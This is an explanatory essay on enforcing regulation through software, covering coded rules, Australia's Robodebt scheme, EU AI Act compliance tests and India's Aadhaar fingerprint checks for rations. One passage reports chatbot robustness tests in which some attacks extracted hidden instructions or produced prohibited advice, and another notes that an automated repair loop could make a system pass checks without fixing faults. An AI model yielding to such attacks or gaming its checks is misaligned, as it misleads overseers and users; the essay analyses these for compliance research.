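# Encoding regulatory rules into digital infrastructure rather than statute

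## How a rule can be enforced by a technical system

Governments usually regulate by writing a rule into a statute and punishing people who break it. They can instead build the rule into software or hardware that the regulated activity has to pass through, so that a machine applies it by blocking an act, attaching conditions to it or recording it. This is called a coded rule. Welfare offices, payment networks and systems for exchanging personal data already use coded rules, and some regulators and engineers want to apply them to AI training, AI chips and AI agents. India has gone furthest, with public agencies and private firms building their services on shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, known as digital public infrastructure (DPI). Indians use the term techno-legal regulation for combining legal duties with technical controls that enforce or prove compliance.

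A legislature can enact a one-sentence rule that lets a lender see a borrower's bank statements for six months, and only to assess a loan. A lender who reads the statements in order to sell insurance then breaks the law. If somebody notices, the borrower or a regulator can bring a case, and a court will decide whether the insurance was part of assessing the loan.

An engineer can build the same rule into a gateway, a program through which all statements must pass to get from banks to lenders. Each request includes the lender's identity, the borrower's account number, a purpose code and the date. The program compares these with the permission the borrower gave. It sends the statements if the purpose code is the one for loan assessment and fewer than six months have passed. Otherwise, it returns an error message, and there is no breach to punish because the lender doesn't receive the statements.

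The engineer who wrote that program had to settle questions that the legislature could leave open, such as whether the six months run from the application, the permission or the first viewing. The program also enforces a slightly different rule from the one in the statute. It checks the purpose that the lender typed in, because it cannot observe the real one. The statute limits when a lender may see a statement, but the program limits only when the lender may retrieve it, so a lender who downloads a statement on the last day still has the file in the seventh month.

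| | Statute | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Legislators, in public | Engineers, from a specification that a regulator, a company or an industry body supplies |
| When it acts | After a breach, if someone detects it and complains | At the moment of the act, every time |
| Who can make an exception | Officials and judges, and the parties, who may choose not to complain | Only a person to whom the designers gave an override, a procedure for setting the program's decision aside |
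| How people challenge it | They argue in court about what the words mean and whether they fit the facts | They complain to the operator, or sue if some law gives them grounds |
| How it changes | The legislature amends it, or a court reads it differently | The operator installs an update, perhaps in an afternoon and without telling anyone |

Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, contrasts what people ought to do with what they can do. After an unauthorised drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people called for better rules, and the British government announced a wider no-fly zone and new police powers. Others wanted equipment that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, which would leave the drone's owner no choice about whether to comply. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*,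 count guidance as normative only if people can disobey it, and on that view a lender facing the gateway neither obeys nor disobeys.

### Law, architecture and software

Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical capabilities and design choices, as well as governments, impose rules on participants in computer networks. Even users' own settings create local defaults. A browser that keeps tracking files unless the user switches them off, for example, contains a privacy rule that no legislature passed. Reidenberg called these rules lex informatica and urged policymakers to understand and encourage them. Kaminski (2023) draws from the article the lesson that people outside legal institutions are creating their own regulatory force, and that anyone who designs law for technology has to deal with them.

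*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes four kinds of constraint that regulate what a person does. Law and social norms both threaten punishment after the fact, law through the state and norms through a community. Markets constrain by price. Architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it, including the parts other people built, makes some things difficult or impossible. For example, nobody can see through a wall, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. Online, code constrains people in the same way as architecture. A lender tempted to misuse bank statements might face a fine, the contempt of other bankers, a fee for each statement and a gateway that rejects the request. These constraints can support one another or compete, and their combined effect is what matters for policy.

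Lessig argued that companies or governments could change the internet's design so that rules could be enforced online. His main target was the belief, common in the 1990s, that governments could not regulate the internet. A ban on selling pornography to children worked in shops, where a shopkeeper could see that a customer was a child, but failed online because the requests a website received at that time all looked alike. *On liberty in cyberspace* compares two kinds of digital certificate that would enforce the same age limit. One would show only that its holder was an adult, while the other would disclose the holder's name, address, age and citizenship whenever a site asked about any of them. Which kind people got would depend on the incentives of those who wrote the code.

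In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) agreed that code regulates but disagreed that it does so in the way a building does. Like a wall, software runs without further human effort and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But walls are crude, while programmers can implement any rule they can state precisely. They could even make a virtual drinks machine give its entire stock to a customer who pays a dime during one five-minute window a month. Grimmelmann derived four attributes of software as a regulator from these features.

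Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the outcome in advance (a limit of 55 miles an hour), from standards, which call for judgment in each case (driving with reasonable care). A program contains only rules. Its output can depend only on facts its programmer thought of, so a plea of hardship has no effect unless someone provided for it. This remains largely true with machine learning. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) gives the example of a fraud-detection system that halts benefit payments. A model may estimate the probability of fraud, but the system's designers have already set the threshold at which payments stop.

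Technical enforcement can be opaque. A lender whose request fails may not learn why. In a system with many components written by different teams, even an expert may struggle to find the rule responsible or its author. Users see only their own results, one at a time, which makes systematic discrimination hard to detect.

People cannot ignore a rule enforced by software, whereas they ignore the law a good deal, often sensibly. Grimmelmann cites Robert Ellickson's research on whalers, who settled by custom which ship owned a whale, without involving the courts unless somebody sued. A program applies its rule to every transaction, even when both sides would prefer another arrangement, and they must then undo the result.

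Software that enforces a rule can fail suddenly. One wrong character can open a security hole, and an attacker who replaces the program gains all the control that the original programmer had.

Grimmelmann meant the list as a test of where software is the right tool. Online auctions and electronic stock exchanges pass because their rules are simple and well understood and the people trading want the system to work. Copy protection for music and films does poorly because many users would rather get around it and a single successful attack can do great damage. The loan gateway falls somewhere in between, because borrowers have good reason to want it to work but a lender that also sells insurance may not.

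### The case for coded rules, and the objection from due process

Much of the appeal of automated enforcement is its low cost. Grimmelmann estimated in 2005 that a thousand-dollar computer could perform about a hundred million billion operations in its useful life, so handling one more case costs almost nothing. A gateway can also check every request as it arrives, while a regulator's inspectors can review a sample of a lender's files only months later. American welfare agencies adopted automation early. According to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), Texas expected automation to let it cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years, and Florida shrank the department that handled benefits by 43 per cent. Supporters also promised consistency, since a program applies a rule the same way in every office.

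The argument that computed law would be fairer deserves more weight than critics tend to give it. As Markou (2026) describes it in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie argue in *The Legal Singularity* that uncertain law favours whoever can pay for lawyers, and that a computed legal order with an immediate answer to practically any question would be more just as well as cheaper. The borrower in the loan example is unlikely ever to sue a bank, and a right that the borrower cannot afford to enforce may well be worth less than a gateway that works. Markou concedes that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but denies that computation removes discretion. Markou argues that discretion moves to the people who choose data, set thresholds and handle exceptions, and that they work through procurement and vendor contracts, which are harder for the public to enter than a courtroom.

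Citron's more specific objection is that an automated system makes general rules and decides individual cases in one operation, and can do so without the safeguards that American law attaches to each. Due process obliges an agency to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important, such as a welfare benefit. When an agency makes a general rule, it must usually publish a proposal and invite comments instead. Programmers alter a policy when they translate it into code, usually without meaning to, and the altered version applies to everyone without anyone having had a chance to comment on it.

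Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, which started work in September 2004 and went on to produce hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the rules. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. These figures show only that Colorado built a bad system. A better one might have beaten the old rate, and agencies that decide cases by hand make mistakes too. The more damaging finding is that, years later, people who lost benefits still could not readily tell whether the cause was a wrong fact about them or a wrong rule in the software, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. People who cannot find out what to challenge gain little from an appeal, and Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume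 the computer is right.

Hildebrandt is concerned with contestability, the possibility of disputing what a rule means as well as whether someone broke it. Written law is contestable because its words can be read in more than one way. A legislature enacts a term such as "reasonable" or "good faith", an official applies it, and an independent court makes the final decision on whether the official read it correctly. A coded rule combines enactment, interpretation and application in a single step, because whoever removes the ambiguity from the text decides future cases in advance. Hildebrandt says this "freezes the future". Engineers can keep adding exceptions and still miss a circumstance nobody foresaw.

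One reply is that software is easier to amend than a statute, as the table above shows, but an update only helps later users. A borrower whose loan fell through last month needs someone who can review the case and reverse the outcome. Hildebrandt accepts that the output of such a system can be challenged in court as long as the system operates under the rule of law, and expects much litigation as a result. The objection is therefore strongest against systems that lack records, an override or a route to a judge, and it is also stronger against some kinds of coded rule than others.

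### Blocking, attaching conditions, recording

A blocking system makes the forbidden act fail. The loan gateway does this, as does a payment network that rejects transfers above a limit. Most legal scholarship on software code concerns blocking, and Grimmelmann's claim that software cannot be ignored applies best to this kind of enforcement.

A system can allow an act subject to conditions. The gateway might release the statements with a machine-readable note of the permitted purpose and the deletion date. India's consent artefact, a signed record of what data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long, does roughly this. The deletion date is technically enforced only if the lender's software carries out the deletion. Otherwise, it is a legal promise in machine-readable form. The gateway could instead release only a monthly average, which limits the data shared without needing the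 lender's cooperation.

A system that only records lets everybody act but keeps evidence of what they did. The lender can open any statement, and the system records who opened which one and when. The system detects violations but leaves judgment and punishment to the law, so a court can still hear the lender's reasons. The weaknesses are that the harm has already occurred, somebody must read the log, and whoever runs the log may be tempted to edit it. To guard against editing, engineers use an append-only log, which accepts new entries but exposes any attempt to alter or remove old ones. They often build it with a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes.

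Designers often combine the three methods. Many hospitals lock patient records but give doctors an emergency override. The doctor states a reason, the record opens, and the system logs the event for someone to review. The lock covers ordinary cases, the override lets doctors treat an unconscious patient, and the log deters abuse of the override.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

All of these controls need a way to verify that a message, a permission or a program is what it appears to be. Four techniques provide most of this verification.

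A hash is a short fingerprint of a digital file. A public formula turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit produces a completely different hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a hash. If a bank publishes the hash of a statement in January, anyone who receives the statement in June can recompute the hash and see whether the file has changed. The check does not show whether the statement was accurate in January.

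A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the file to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but cannot use the public key to produce signatures. In the loan example, the borrower's permission would carry a digital signature, so a lender could not invent a permission or extend one from six months to twelve. However, anyone who steals the private key can sign as its owner, and a signature is not evidence that the borrower understood the form.

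Hashes and signatures protect a file from undetected change, but they do not control what the recipient does with it. A trusted execution environment is meant to provide that control by keeping code and data in a protected area of a processor, hidden even from whoever operates the machine. A lender could run its credit-scoring program inside one. The statements would enter encrypted, the processor would decrypt them only within the protected area, and only a score would come out. The lender's staff should be unable to read the statements, even with full control of the rest of the computer.

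The bank, at a distance, needs some assurance that such an environment exists and that the right program is running in it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which device is running and which software it has loaded, provides this in a few steps:

1. The bank sends the lender's machine a fresh random number, so that the lender cannot reuse an old reply.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program in its protected area.
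3. It signs the hash and the random number with a private key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The bank verifies the signature, compares the hash with that of the program it examined earlier, and sends the statements only if the two match.

Attestation identifies a program but does not check whether it behaves properly, so the hash will still match if the approved scoring program discriminates unlawfully. The bank also has to trust the manufacturer, which now helps enforce a banking rule it did not write.

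### What can go wrong, and what remains for law

Three risks recur wherever regulators use coded rules, and the loan gateway could suffer from each.

- **Rigidity** is a coded rule's failure to handle cases its authors did not foresee, or to change when the law or the facts change. Example: a court orders a lender to produce a statement in the seventh month, and the gateway still rejects the request.
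- **Capture** is control of a rule's design or operation by parties who gain from it. Example: the large banks that run the gateway set a connection fee that their smaller rivals cannot pay.
- **Gaming** is satisfying the test a system applies while defeating the purpose of the rule. Example: a lender enters the code for loan assessment in order to look for insurance customers.

Rigidity, capture and gaming also occur in ordinary law, where statutes go out of date, industries lobby and companies look for loopholes, but code changes how much each one matters. Rigidity can begin when a rule is translated into software. Under the American food-stamp rules of Citron's time, unemployed adults without children could receive only three months of help, subject to six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron saw that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave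 out the exceptions. Capture can happen without corruption, because someone has to write the code, and Lessig observed that where government steps back, private interests with their own ends take its place. Fixed tests encourage gaming, which Hildebrandt connects with Goodhart's law, in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Hardly any real scheme relies on code alone to address these risks, so the phrase "code is law", which Lessig made famous, describes such schemes poorly. The loan gateway is effective only if a law requires banks and lenders to use it and forbids them to obtain statements any other way. The law would also have to specify who may change the program, who pays when it fails and where a borrower can complain. Ződi and Bódig reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. They think code is unlikely to supersede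 law and that balancing the two is a hard practical problem.

Enforcement of the loan rule is fairly easy to divide sensibly between machines and people. A machine can count six months more reliably than any inspector, but it cannot determine why a lender wants to see a bank statement. Enforcing that half of the rule requires a record of each request, an investigator with the power to ask questions, and a penalty for lying about the purpose.

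## Turning legal text into code: Robodebt and the EU AI Act

Software that applies a rule reliably enforces the law only if the rule matches the law. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued welfare debts with an automated scheme, now called Robodebt. Its central calculation was arithmetically correct but applied a rule that parliament had never passed. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021).

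### How averaging created debts

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the Social Security Act 1991 bases each payment on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight. The aim is to help people when they need it, so someone who works for half the year can still claim in the weeks without wages. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers had to give the tax office only each worker's total earnings and the period they covered, which could be a whole financial year.

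The department had compared the two records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched real earnings. Robodebt took most of the officers out of the process, and from September 2016 the department sent out about 20,000 notices a week. The scheme worked like this:

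1. A computer compared the employer's total with the earnings the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this average and treated any excess as a debt, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
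5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the year's other 13. While out of work, they receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The person reports everything truthfully, but the employer gives the tax office only the annual total.

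| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None claimed | A$75 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$425 |

The average of A$1,000 is A$850 above the limit, so the system cuts the benefit by A$425. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525, and the penalty would raise it to A$6,077.50. The same calculation would be correct for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that the scheme assumed many recipients had stable earnings all year, which policymakers had long known to be untrue.

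A government normally has to establish a debt it claims, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove it, using records up to five years old. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. Many people had moved and never saw the letter, and pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Replying could also lead to a debt, because some people logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was accurate, without any warning that the department would then spread it across the year. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, and the notices did not explain the calculation.

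### Why it lasted, and what the inquiries established

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. In a February 2015 minute to ministers, officials acknowledged that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Unlike the errors in Colorado, where programmers mistranslated the benefit rules by accident, Robodebt's income averaging was what officials wanted, so better programmers would not have prevented it.

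Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said at least 424 rulings went against averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 accepted it, though the inquiry found that these had not considered the relevant law. The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions or change the scheme.

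AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) pointed out that the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier, so recipients could not cite cases that others had won there. The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

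External oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court, and it cleared four other people. Averaging ended in late 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that it did not comply with the legislation.

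A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. The government had already promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. As part of that settlement, the court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging, with no other evidence that the person earned a constant income. This wording still allows averaging as evidence about someone with a steady wage, which is roughly how officers used it before 2015.

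Using documents that the Royal Commission made public, claimants argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared, and the case reopened. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can generally take A$1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company that funded part of the litigation has since appealed over its share.

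SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The budget measure that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Official code, and how accurately people write it

New Zealand, France and the Australian state of New South Wales have experimented with publishing law in a form that a computer can run, alongside the ordinary text. Supporters call this "rules as code". Ideally, drafters, policy officials and programmers write the statute and the program together, so that agencies and companies can use one official version instead of each writing its own.

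An official program implementing the Social Security Act would have required the recipient's earnings for each fortnight. Robodebt's designers had only an annual total, and a form with 26 boxes would have made the mismatch hard to miss. However, the program could not have stopped them from entering the fortnightly average in every box.

Even a simple law can produce very different programs. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a real car journey and asked each to write software that issued speeding tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. Someone had to decide whether ten seconds at 56 miles an hour was one offence, ten or none, because the speed limit did not specify this.

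In *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues had legally trained people encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code against shared programming conventions made the versions much more alike, but even with legal training, the coders ran into ambiguities that only legal interpretation could resolve.

Language models have made a first draft of the code easier to produce. Samyar Janatian and colleagues, in *From Text to Structure* (2023), used GPT-4 to turn legislation into step-by-step decision paths, and in a blind comparison reviewers rated 60 per cent of them equal to or better than paths written by people. Ariel Kennan and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), tried several models on the rules for American food and health benefits. They found the models useful, but complex rules still required extra reference material and human supervision.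 Models have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate how accurately current models would encode clear rules. But when a statute allows two readings, even a more capable model has no authority to choose between them.

### From "appropriate" robustness to a pass mark

The Australian Act specified a quantity, income per fortnight, whereas much of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses loosely worded standards. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no numbers.

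*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns these duties into 43 tests that a computer can mark as passed or failed. The tests run before a company deploys a new version of its system, during deployment, and while the system is in use. They cover where data came from (seven tests), monitoring of outputs (five), human oversight (seven), robustness (nine), changes in risk (eight), and the audit log that the Act requires (seven). Each test also records which article it applied and the result.

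Some duties are fairly easy to turn into code. A chatbot that answers from a collection of documents may behave differently when the documents change, even though the underlying model does not. The Act requires a fresh formal assessment only after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether new documents count. One of the 43 tests compares the hash of the current collection with the one recorded at the last assessment and requires a new review if they differ.

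Robustness is harder. It means, roughly, how well a system keeps working properly when someone tries to make it misbehave. Paul and Nandy measure the share of a set of attacks that the system withstands, and compare it with a threshold:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level of robustness that the system's provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that level that the company declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official European standard.

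Suppose a provider claims that its system withstands 95 per cent of attacks, the tolerance is three percentage points and the floor is 90 per cent. The threshold is then 92 per cent. A system that withstands exactly 92 per cent passes, but it would fail if the provider had declared a tolerance of two points. The provider can also make the test easier by claiming less. With the same three-point tolerance, a claim of 93 per cent would lower the threshold to the floor.

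Paul and Nandy turn the phrase "possible biases" into code in a similar way. Their software sends a chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the customer's apparent age or income. It then compares eight measurable features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something and how often they hedge. The chatbot fails if any feature varies with the customer's background more than chance would explain. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features will miss other kinds of bias.

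They tried the framework on two business systems and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The first was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. The tests found all eight problems the manual audit had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. In one case the chatbot's rate of false answers had risen from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent over six weeks, as the company replaced the documents without reassessing the risk. The second system wrote marketing copy, and the tests matched all four of the auditors' findings.

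The saving in labour is impressive, but two systems are a small sample, and agreement with the auditors is weaker evidence than it seems. Paul and Nandy concede that a "failure" means a gap relative to their own reading of the Act, whose interpretation courts and regulators have yet to settle. The marketing system was not high-risk, so Articles 8 to 15 did not apply to it, yet three of its four failures concerned duties under those articles. Only the fourth, a missing machine-readable label on AI-generated content, breached a duty that did apply. A company that treated all four as legal violations would be holding itself to stricter rules than the Act imposes.

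In the chatbot robustness test, 23 per cent of attacks extracted the system's hidden instructions and 8 per cent produced prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy report both as failures, but their account omits the baseline, tolerance and floor. The verdict can depend heavily on those figures. For example, 92 per cent of attacks did not produce prohibited advice, which would have passed under the illustrative threshold above.

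Even a complete set of numbers may be open to interpretation. The company's staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the software classified as far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. If that means a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, the company needed to review 59, only slightly more than it did. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the company needed to review about 385.

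### Automated repair and registered agents

Two other proposals from 2026 would automate more of the compliance work. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that human experts cannot keep up with AI systems that contain dozens of models and change constantly. Their January blueprint uses two programs. An "Inspector" checks a system against the law and identifies which component violates which provision. A "Mechanic" then repairs the fault, for example by filtering the training data or retraining the model, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violations. Ideally, the repaired system would go back into service without a person testing it first.

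Marino and Lane treat a false pass as the most damaging error and propose a benchmark for measuring how often an Inspector makes mistakes. But the benchmark needs correct answers, so somebody must first decide what counts as "appropriate" robustness. The repair cycle can also produce false passes, since a program that keeps changing a system until it passes the checks may get it to pass without fixing the fault.

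In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, programs that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November, would register every agent and tie it to an identifiable person or company legally responsible for it. A machine-readable legal instrument, such as a contract, would be attached cryptographically to the agent, and software would check the agent's actions against it as they happened. The instrument could also incorporate the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. Withdrawing the agent's authority would act as a kill switch.

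Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as a case of automated decisions causing harm without adequate legal control. Their register would show who was responsible, but everybody already knew that the Australian government was. The dispute was over what the law required, and the tribunal decisions on that question were mostly unpublished and conflicted with each other. If software had consulted "the law in force" in 2017, someone would have had to load Carney's ruling and rank it above the department's legal advice. Blycha and colleagues list the governance of the register and empirical testing among their open questions.

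### Who may choose the number

Under the Governance-as-Code formula, the provider supplies the baseline, the company declares the tolerance, and whoever publishes the benchmark or writes the standard sets the floor. No legislature or court has approved any of these numbers. That is not improper in itself, because the law often leaves the first judgment to the people it regulates. A driver in fog decides what speed is reasonable, and a court may later decide that the driver was wrong. A company can likewise set its own threshold, provided someone independent can reject it. The danger is that people will treat a passed test as final, and Paul and Nandy warn that passing is no substitute for legal judgment.

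They defend the method on the grounds that a declared threshold can at least be inspected and disputed. An assessor can see each number and its source, and if a court later requires a higher number, the company changes a setting. This is a real improvement on an auditor deciding privately that a system is robust enough, or a programmer burying the figure in the code. People who received a Robodebt notice could not see how the department had calculated the sum.

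Inspection did not stop Robodebt, however. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for community services had told the minister that averaging was producing errors. Anyone could find out what was wrong with the rule, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The people best placed to dispute it were often poor or ill, and each could challenge only their own debt.

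A company's declared threshold could last just as long. The Governance-as-Code records are meant for assessors, and a customer who gets bad advice from the chatbot may never learn that a threshold exists. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions to independent experts, giving people a clear route to review, and considering a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. According to BTW Media, a government update in March 2026 still listed important parts of the work on automated decisions and auditing as unfinished.

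For the AI Act, the equivalent would be thresholds that outsiders can read and a regulator or court whose ruling on one threshold applies to similar systems. Without these, a customer who proves that 92 per cent was too low may win compensation, as hundreds of people won their appeals against Robodebt, while the company keeps using it for everyone else.

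## Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

In India's ration shops, a household that qualifies for subsidised grain should get it, and nobody else should collect it in that household's name. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, this rule is lawful, and hardly anyone objects to it. The hard part is identifying the household. Most shops now use a fingerprint reader connected to Aadhaar, the national identity system, but the reader sometimes rejects people entitled to the grain.

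India launched Aadhaar in 2009 to give every resident a unique number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. Its designers wanted to prevent leakage from welfare programmes, meaning money or goods lost before they reach the intended recipients, according to Agrawal, Singh and colleagues' *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020). The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the database. *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), reports about 1.34 billion living holders and more than 170 billion completed identity checks.

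The Public Distribution System supplies grain to about 800 million people through local shops run by dealers. Most qualifying households are entitled to five kilograms per person each month, currently free. Dealers can sell grain on the open market for much more than they earn by handing it out, so some of it has always gone missing.

### One visit to the ration shop

An entitled person can lose the grain at any of six steps.

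| What should happen | How an entitled person can fail |
|---|---|
| A resident enrols in Aadhaar and receives a number | Some people, often old or isolated, never enrolled |
| An official links the number to the household's ration card | Nobody makes the link, or two records spell a name differently, and the state may cancel the card |
| A member of the household places a finger on the dealer's device | The only linked member is ill or away, or work and age have worn the fingerprint down |
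| The device sends the scan and the number to UIDAI over a network | The shop has no signal or power, or the server does not reply |
| UIDAI's software compares the scan with the stored fingerprint and answers yes or no | The software fails to recognise the right finger |
| After a yes, the device shows the household's entitlement and the dealer weighs out the grain | The dealer hands over less than the device records |

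If each step in this sequence worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, nearly 6 per cent of visits would still go wrong. The fifth step also requires someone to choose how closely two scans must match. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software scores their similarity and accepts any score above a set threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful owners.

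Many failed fingerprint checks take up people's time but don't deprive them of food. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), a review of a decade of research, cites a survey in Rajasthan in which fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt, but about 96 per cent passed within four. Of those who went home without rations after a failed check, 70 per cent had to come back the next day, which can cost a day labourer a day's wages.

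The review also separates two kinds of theft. In identity fraud, somebody collects grain on a fake or duplicate card, known in India as a "ghost". In quantity fraud, a real customer comes to the shop and the dealer keeps part of the ration. A fingerprint reader can stop identity fraud but does little about quantity fraud, because the customer has to scan a finger to get anything, and the dealer can then record 20 kilograms and hand over 18. Customers could in theory refuse to scan until they had the full amount, but Muralidharan and colleagues consider it an open question whether any do.

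### What happened in Jharkhand

The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar arranged with the state government to introduce the fingerprint readers in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries in total. Shops in 87 sub-districts switched early, and the other 45 served as a comparison. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), they measured leakage as the difference between the grain sent to shops, according to official records, and the grain received by households, based on a sample of roughly 3,800.

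Requiring a fingerprint did not reduce leakage. The state kept sending each shop its usual allocation whatever the device recorded, so dealers who had been withholding grain could continue. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household. Rations fell in value by about 10 per cent for the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

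In mid-2017 the state began using the data to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop's customers were entitled to 1,000 kilograms a month and the device recorded 900 kilograms handed over, the state assumed that the dealer still had 100 kilograms and sent only 900 the next month. A dealer who had sold the missing 100 kilograms had to find replacement grain or give customers less. The state also counted stock that should have built up in earlier months, much of which had left the shop long before.

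This reconciliation coincided with a large drop in leakage and a significant drop in what households received. Dealers evidently passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. The evidence is weaker than for the fingerprint check, since the state did not choose at random which shops to reconcile and the economists had to compare periods before and after the change. Still, it is hard to see why else households would have lost grain at just that moment. Across all the changes, the economists estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

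Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to nonexistent households. The Wire reports that economists found close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. The state had treated gaps in its records as evidence against people, as the officials behind Robodebt did.

### How much money Aadhaar saved

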